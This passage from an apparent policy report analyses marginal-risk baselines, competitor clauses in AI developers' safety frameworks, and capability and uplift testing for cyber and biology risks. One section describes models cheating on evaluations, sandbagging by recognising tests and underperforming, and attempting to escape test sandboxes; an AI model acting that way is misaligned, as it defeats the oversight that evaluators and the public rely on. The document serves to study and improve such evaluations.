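The company can also run the calculation in reverse, starting from a limit on expected harm to find the highest acceptable success rate. With 1,000 attempts a year and $5 million in harm per success, each percentage point of extra success costs $50 million a year. A limit of $10 million therefore allows a public release to raise the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, from 2% to 2.2%. For vetted access at 5% exposure, the same limit allows four points, from 2% to 6%. The company can state both thresholds without mentioning dollars or victims.

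The company would have great trouble directly measuring a rise in the success rate from 2% to 2.2%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 80,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to detect that difference reliably. Testers have to measure something else instead, such as whether the model helps with the stage of the attack where most criminals fail. Even there they are unlikely to detect a very small improvement, so in practice the company would need a more cautious rule, such as no public release for a model that gives *any* clear help at that stage. The risk limit then justifies caution about that stage, but it no longer determines exactly where the threshold goes.

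The threshold also depends on how many attempts criminals make, which is uncertain. If they make 10,000 a year instead of 1,000, the permitted increase shrinks from 0.2 points to 0.02. If they make only 100, it grows to two points, and the model in the example just passes. A company that wanted to release this model would only need to persuade itself that there were 100 attempts, and for many attacks nobody has good enough counts to prove it wrong.

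This is a strong reason to follow Koessler and colleagues' advice and decide mainly by the capability threshold. If the company settles its estimates of attempts and losses before it knows how good or how profitable the next model is, it has less opportunity to adjust them afterwards. But the threshold goes out of date, because criminals may turn to a new kind of attack or defenders may fix the weakness that the old one exploited. A company could revise its estimates on a fixed schedule, separately from any release. It could also compare the threshold with a fresh estimate of harm for each important model and investigate any large disagreement.

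### Compared with what?

The 2% in the example is the success rate "without the model", which could mean without this model or without any AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. The choice of baseline can affect the result more than anything about the model itself. The table uses invented rates and changes only the baseline, keeping the new model's success rate at 4%, with 1,000 attempts and $5 million per success.

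| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Harm added by a public release |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 2% | $100 million a year |
| Today's internet, without a chatbot | 2.2% | $90 million a year |
| The best models of 2023 | 2.4% | $80 million a year |
| The best rival model today | 3.9% | $5 million a year |

Only the comparison with a rival brings the model under the $10 million limit.

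Google DeepMind's framework uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a similar starting point. Its risk modellers first estimate each factor for attackers who don't use language models, relying heavily on past cases and historical frequencies, and then estimate what language models add. This becomes harder every year, because fewer attackers work without AI and the old frequencies describe older defences. The method also works differently for loss of control, where there is no baseline to subtract because without AI there is no system to lose control of.

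*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that tests of uplift for weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with what people can find through internet searches. This comparison is easy to set up, since researchers only have to withhold the model from half the participants. But search engines now offer AI-written answers, so the internet-only baseline is no longer fixed unless researchers block those answers.

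A past year gives a more stable baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for its High level in biology. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for novel chemical and biological weapons. These baselines measure how much AI has changed the danger since those years, which matters more than the effect of a single release if the aim is to limit the total danger. They don't show what would happen if a company cancelled one release, because attackers in 2026 would still have newer tools than those of 2021 or 2023.

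Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. There is a good argument for leaving them out when the company can still withdraw them. If last year's chatbot already helps criminals, its maker can restrict both that chatbot and the new one, so it has no reason to treat the harm from the old one as unavoidable. This argument doesn't apply to published weights, because nobody can recall them. Even so, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects judging each downloadable model against the company's previous one, and calls it a slippery slope.

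### From open weights to rivals' models

The idea of marginal risk gained influence in the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that research on the dangers of these models had often failed to show how much risk they added beyond existing technology. They proposed that researchers start with a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and only then look for evidence of added risk and ask how easily defenders could deal with it.

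The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took a similar approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), comparing open models with closed models and other technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the weights available at the time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

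In this debate, the baseline prevented a double standard. A government would have little reason to ban an open model for offering information that any library or closed chatbot also provides. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still treats an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow. Users can retrain a downloadable model, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards are easy to get around, as with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers should therefore specify in advance which changes would trigger a new comparison.

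Companies then began using marginal risk to decide how strong their own safeguards need to be. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. Microsoft includes currently available open-weight models in its comparison. Amazon looks for a material uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools, which may include other companies' models. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the protocols would depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September but kept a provision that lets it adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

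Williams and colleagues point out that this would look odd in other industries. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find a relative test in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. But a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the railway becomes no more dangerous if each replacement is no worse. A new AI model is often added to older ones that people can still use, so the total risk can rise even if each model is no more dangerous than the last.

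### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first "rigorously confirm" the situation and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

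These conditions are stricter than a promise to match the competition, but they are hard to apply. According to Williams and colleagues, a company would have to establish how capable the rival's model is, although the rival's published results may be exaggerated or come from different tests. It would also have to know the rival's safeguards, some of which may be secret, and decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase in total risk. If it overestimates the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will wrongly conclude that it can lower its own safeguards, and these are the errors a company under commercial pressure is most likely to make.

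The clause is easiest to apply when the rival has published its model's weights, as in the comparison OpenAI made for its own gpt-oss release, because OpenAI can run the model itself and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But the requirement to be "more protective" gives little reassurance in that case, because if the rival's safeguards stop almost nothing, OpenAI could meet the requirement with safeguards that stop very little.

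Developers face more pressure to use such a clause when safeguards cost more. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A competitor that skips safeguards this expensive can charge less or train more.

### Anthropic's marginal risk analysis

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, said the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, and only after consulting the government. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the exception widened in October 2024 to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government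 for regulation if it used the exception.

In version 3, this reasoning moved from a footnote to the centre of the policy. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on all developers, so if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is a large assumption, because even if Anthropic can't avoid them, the rivals that pose them could, and so could governments.

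Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

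The policy includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
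- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although the pressure to cut corners is greatest in that situation. In such a race, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and would "strongly consider" pausing.

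Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because a lack of evidence used to leave the strong safeguards in place and now leaves them optional. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

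Defenders of the change reply that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic had kept both its promise to pause and the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. That incentive remains, since an argument about marginal risk can still justify a release, but the company must now make that argument openly and get the board and the Trust to accept it.

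### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the $10 million limit and compares its new model with the best one already available. The first model raises the attackers' success rate from 2% to 2.2%, which adds $10 million a year in expected harm, so it passes. The next developer takes 2.2% as its baseline, raises the rate to 2.4% and passes too. After ten such releases the rate is 4%, and AI adds $100 million a year in expected harm. In the original example, a single release that added the same amount failed the test by a factor of ten. Five developers that each release two models a year would reach that total in one year, all while following the rule.

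Risk grows faster if the rule allows a percentage increase over current risk. If each release raises the success rate by a tenth of its present value, the first step is again from 2% to 2.2%, but after twenty releases the rate is about 13.5%, compared with 6% under the fixed limit. The twentieth release alone adds about $61 million a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That happens under a percentage limit, because the increases compound, but not under a fixed dollar limit, which allows the same increase each time.

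With a fixed baseline of 2%, only the first release would pass. The tenth developer would have to show that attackers using its model had no more than a 2.2% chance of success, or restrict access until the added harm was small enough. A fixed baseline stops the drift, but it can block a release that would change very little.

### Whether holding back alone lowers the risk

Suppose a rival has already published weights that give every attacker a 3.9% chance of success, so total harm is $195 million a year. If a careful developer releases its own model, which raises that chance to 4%, the total becomes $200 million. Holding the model back therefore prevents only $5 million of harm a year, and hospitals and software companies may lose far more than that in benefits. A fixed baseline would attribute $100 million of harm to this developer, even though it could prevent only $5 million. Taken by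 itself, the decision to release looks reasonable.

The conclusion depends on attackers using the rival's model. Downloadable models need suitable hardware and some skill, so suppose only 300 of the 1,000 attempts use it and the rest succeed at the old rate of 2%. The average success rate is then about 2.6%, and total harm is $128.5 million. A convenient public service that raises the success rate to 4% for every attempt would add $71.5 million in harm. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged only if the risk doesn't grow with the number of people using risky models. They doubt this condition holds for accidents such as harmful health advice, where more users almost certainly means more victims.

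Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that two models are more dangerous together than either is alone. An attack might have two stages, with success rates of 10% and 20%, which gives the usual 2% overall. The rival's model doubles the first rate and the new model doubles the second. Either model alone brings the total to 4%, but an attacker who uses both succeeds 8% of the time. The new model adds $100 million in expected harm compared with a world without AI, but $200 million compared with a world that already has the rival's model. A baseline that includes rivals' models is therefore not always the more lenient choice.

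The marginal test has a different weakness when a disaster can happen only once. An exchange under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. If one developer withdraws, the chance falls only to 96%. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, and all three would pass a limit of five points. The test correctly measures what one developer can achieve alone, but it omits the 99.2-point reduction that all three could achieve by agreeing to stop.

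Koessler and colleagues fear a similar outcome if companies include their competitors' *expected* models in the baseline. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues describe how one company lowering its safeguards could also lead many others to lower theirs at once, because its model now counts in everyone's baseline. A company would have to include these reactions to estimate the effect of its release properly, and the simple calculation that gave $5 million leaves them out.

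Anthropic's argument for staying in the race also depends on how others react. It believes a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, making the world less safe. This could be true, but it needs evidence that the research, or the company's example, reduces the risk from competitors by more than the company's own models increase it by speeding competitors up. Williams and Freund consider the collective action problem real, but note that a pause could have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted others to act. Nobody has tested either prediction because, as Anthropic wrote in July 2026, the situation it is preparing for had not yet arisen.

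A company can calculate and publish both comparisons. In the example, the $5 million figure is relevant to whether cancelling this one release would help, and the $100 million figure to whether the industry as a whole has gone too far. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. To reduce it, someone would have to divide a limit on total harm among competing developers. If a regulator capped the added harm from all models at $50 million a year, five releases that each added $10 million would reach the cap, and the regulator would have to refuse a sixth developer's release even if it added no more harm than the first.

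## Tests of what a model can do

Companies test a model's capabilities with question sets, simulated tasks, and experts who try to get dangerous help from it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, describes tests related to biological weapons. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 57%, against an average of 22% for human experts. In two long simulated virology tasks with access to software tools, it scored 0.81 and 0.94, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. More than a dozen specialists also explored with the model how someone might cause a catastrophe, and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody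 gave a 4.

Question sets cost little to run, and testers can repeat them on every version of a model, but they mostly measure knowledge. The specialists noticed weaknesses that a question set would miss, such as over-complicated plans and guesses stated as confidently as established facts. Their ratings are still opinions, though. One specialist warned that the model may seem most helpful where users know least, because they can't recognise its mistakes.

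Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran many of these tests on a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would hide the ability testers are looking for. For the automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any version.

### Ruling a capability out and showing it is present

A test can rule out a capability by measuring something the dangerous task requires. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, it can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But a model that answers them all may still lack other abilities the task requires. For this reason, Anthropic calls one of its tests, in which the model designs genetic sequences, "necessary but insufficient".

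To show that a model has a dangerous capability, testers need it to do the dangerous task or something very close to it. They can test cybersecurity capabilities by building a network and letting the model attack it, but they can't ethically let a model develop a biological weapon to see whether it works.

Astra's cyber rating went through both stages. In August 2026, the early results were too strong for OpenAI to rule out the Critical level, but they didn't prove that Astra had reached it. By September, the company had more direct evidence. SecurityWeek reported that Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and had on its own found two previously unknown flaws in another test.

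A company can also apply safeguards without first proving that a model has reached a given capability level. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" the three models of that family as High in cybersecurity and biology, which commits it to safeguards in those areas. It also states that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement, a claim that requires evidence ruling out that level.

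### The 32-step network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack. The model being tested starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. AISI usually gives each model ten runs.

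Anterola and colleagues compiled the results in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average but did not finish in any of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Also in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one completion in ten runs for Kimi K3 and seven in ten for the best closed model tested up to then.

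Ten runs are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten, which is compatible with a true rate (the share it would complete over thousands of runs) anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%. If the true rate were 2.5%, ten runs would produce two or more completions about one time in 40, and if it were 56%, they would produce two or fewer about as often. By the usual convention, statisticians reject rates outside those limits. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

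| Model | Completions | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model, July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

These ranges overlap a lot. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as two successes against six would turn up about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5%, but ten failures are too few to show that. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Testers would need around 59 straight failures to make a rate of 5% implausible.

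The counts vary between sources. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 three completions instead of two. It also reports that Mythos Preview's six completions came from a newer version of the model, and that an earlier version had finished three of ten. Chance could easily explain that difference. But the newer version also finished AISI's other simulated network, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real.

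### Why a threshold must fix the computing budget

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A company could therefore keep its model below a threshold by stopping the runs early. AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a criminal willing to spend $850 could use about ten times as many tokens as the test.

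Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once the lower confidence limit on a model's completion rate is above zero. Testers would use a budget of 100 million tokens and fix in advance the number of runs and the software that connects the model to its tools. One completion in ten runs would cross this threshold, because it puts the lower limit at 0.25%. The outcome can therefore depend on one lucky run, which the researchers wanted to prevent. Kimi K3 would have crossed the threshold just before its developer published the weights. Requiring a lower limit above 1% would fix the problem, since that takes two completions in ten.

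The rule also becomes stricter as the number of runs increases. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without completing the task, but only an 8% chance of getting through fifty.

### Results for the newest models

"The Last Ones" is an easy target because it has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

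GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 12 of 12. Even with so few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply a true success rate of at least 74%. Its typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

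GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, although The Decoder had reported that it performed best on the 32-step network. These failures are decent evidence that Sol, with that setup, can't reliably break into a well-secured network. But they don't show whether the next model, which OpenAI released about two months after Sol, could do so.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, sets challenges on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but still none in the top "Elite" class. These results are consistent with the Critical rating, because a model can meet OpenAI's definition without solving Irregular's hardest challenges.

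### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can no longer show what those models are unable to do, or which of them is stronger. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), a company that sells continuous testing of AI systems said public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025.

AISI has the same trouble with its collection of shorter hacking tasks. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly so that it can compare them over time. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take a human expert eight to twelve hours. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task must be before the best models start to fail. The limit keeps the trend measurable, but it makes the scores a poor basis for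 concluding that a model can't do something, because an attacker has no such limit.

A replacement test may not stay useful for long either. Anterola and colleagues chose the 32-step network as their main indicator partly because it was unsaturated. The highest average in their table was 22 steps. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI put the leading American models at 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, those models reached the most severe outcome on about half of the 41 tasks, and by September Astra had its perfect score.

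### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had hoped that if a model crossed one of its original thresholds, this would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Anthropic gave the example of biology, where the models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to get a novice through the practical work. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

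In the meantime, Anthropic has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025. A company can do this alone without knowing whether its model has crossed the threshold. Persuading others is much harder, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

The system card for Mythos Preview, published two months later, shows the same ambiguity. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied strong filters anyway. The company also says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the matching safeguards are already in place, since its judgment of the overall risk then depends less on whether the model has crossed that threshold. This is a sensible use of effort, but outsiders may never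 learn whether the model did.

Automated AI research is becoming similarly hard to rule out, and Anthropic had already found its judgments in this area becoming more subjective. The company used to rely on a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them probably lacked abilities needed to speed up AI development. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on every task, so the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below Anthropic's own threshold for automated AI research.

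Anthropic fell back on trends in overall capability, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. The trend had sped up, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A slower trend would have been fairly convincing evidence that the model was below the threshold, but because the trend had sped up, the conclusion depended on Anthropic's explanation of its own progress.

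### Weak effort, cheating and test recognition

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, the model has to make a piece of code run faster, and the company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard supporting software, just short of that threshold, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version of the software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools connected to it.

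Testers don't always have the time to find the best setup. AISI believes it slightly underestimates downloadable models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. When a model gets stuck partway through the 32-step network, testers can't tell from its progress alone whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't stick to a long plan. Better supporting software might fix the second problem without changing the model.

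Cheating can cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR was estimating the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

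METR considered none of these numbers robust, but concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It had other information, including the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a set of questions. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgment than on its measurements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account, because METR had received sensitive information.

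A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests. It also searched the model's internal workings for signs that it recognised a test without saying so in its written output, and ran experiments that suppressed those signs. Such checks are necessary because a model's written reasoning may leave out important information. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and trusting the model's written reasoning too much.

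Sandbagging mainly threatens conclusions that a model lacks an ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful break-ins show that it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. But if a model fails and may have known it was being tested, the testers need independent evidence that it was trying. More realistic tests should be harder to recognise, though they bring their own risk. Axios notes that models are getting better at attempting to break out of the isolated environments where testers run them.

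### Intermediate warning levels

A threshold set at the final danger is especially hard to apply in biology. A company can't ethically collect the evidence needed to show that a model has crossed it, because that evidence would have to cover nearly the whole path to a weapon. But to argue that the model hasn't crossed it, the company only needs to identify one step where the model still seems weak. Even an honest company will therefore tend to conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and any safeguards it adds will be voluntary.

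One proposal is to keep these thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck on the path to harm. A level might depend on how quickly people complete a difficult step with the model's help, or on how much an expert has to correct its plans. The company would decide in advance which results trigger which safeguards. Once a result reached a warning level, the company would have to act or justify not acting, without waiting for proof of the danger itself.

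Anthropic already has some of what this proposal requires. It regards a median rating of 2 from specialists as a meaningful signal that a model can help with known weapons. It would only have had to tie a safeguard to that score before counting the ratings of Mythos Preview. For now, it treats such results as evidence to weigh. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to the proposal, but they trigger further analysis of the model, and safeguards come later.

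For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues suggest three rising levels of capability: helping with multi-step operations, finding flaws without human help, and carrying out complete intrusions against well-defended targets. They treat the first full completions of the 32-step network as the start of the lowest level. In July they judged that AI systems had reached the middle level for open-source software but not the top one. The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the newest models have now reached the top level, at least against a simulated target.

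If a company ties a warning level to a step that attackers already manage easily, it will restrict a useful model and prevent very little harm. To choose the right steps, a company needs the same hard-to-get knowledge of attackers that it would need to estimate expected harm. Saturation would also affect warning levels, and a company could be tempted to raise a level once its next model was about to reach it. Even so, a company that has to move a published level must explain why, and outsiders can judge the explanation.

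### From ability to use

Convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability can settle a release decision for one threat. If a model fails the early steps of an intrusion even with a large budget and the best available tools, criminals can't rely on it to run the attack for them, so the company doesn't need to estimate how many would try or how much their victims would lose. The company still needs to check whether the model could help a person who handles the other steps, which requires more than a test of the model working alone.

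GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy suggests a high chance of success in attacking a similar network, and a cost of $168 would deter few criminals. But AISI switched off the safeguards that a member of the public would face, and tests on a simulated network can't show whether anyone would use the model for such an attack.

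## Controlled trials of uplift

A controlled trial is an uplift study in which researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use the model might be more skilled or determined than the rest. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences about evenly between the groups, so researchers can attribute a gap in success to the model.

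Researchers running a trial have to decide who takes part, what the control group may use instead of the model, how long participants have and what counts as success. The best-known biology trials made these choices differently and got very different results.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They spent four hours every weekday for eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of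 DNA and producing a virus.

Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI answers in search results. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

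Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

Most of the other measures favour the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, even on a one-sided test for a benefit. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and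 96%, depending on the task.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The participants were not very impressed by the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with access to models rated them less helpful in the last week than in the second, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Four in ten of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier model use didn't predict success in the cell task.

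### Why the trial could miss a doubling

Active Site had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for the project had predicted 12% for the control group and 27% for the model group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than either set of figures implied.

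The probability that a trial detects a real effect of a given size is its statistical power. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the sum in square brackets is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so each group needs about 350 people. Active Site had 77 and 76. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the number of successes per failure), which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

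If models had doubled the success rate, the model group would have finished behind the control group only about one time in 16, so the result is still moderate evidence against a doubling. It is stronger evidence against larger effects. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, well below the 40% that Active Site had planned for.

### Much larger uplift on a computer

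In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of problems related to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without models. The other ten alternated between the two, so each served as their own comparison. The models included several from the Active Site trial, but all the work in this study took place on a computer.

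Novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those with models answered just over 17% correctly, or roughly 3.4 times as many. The odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group, was 4.16, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

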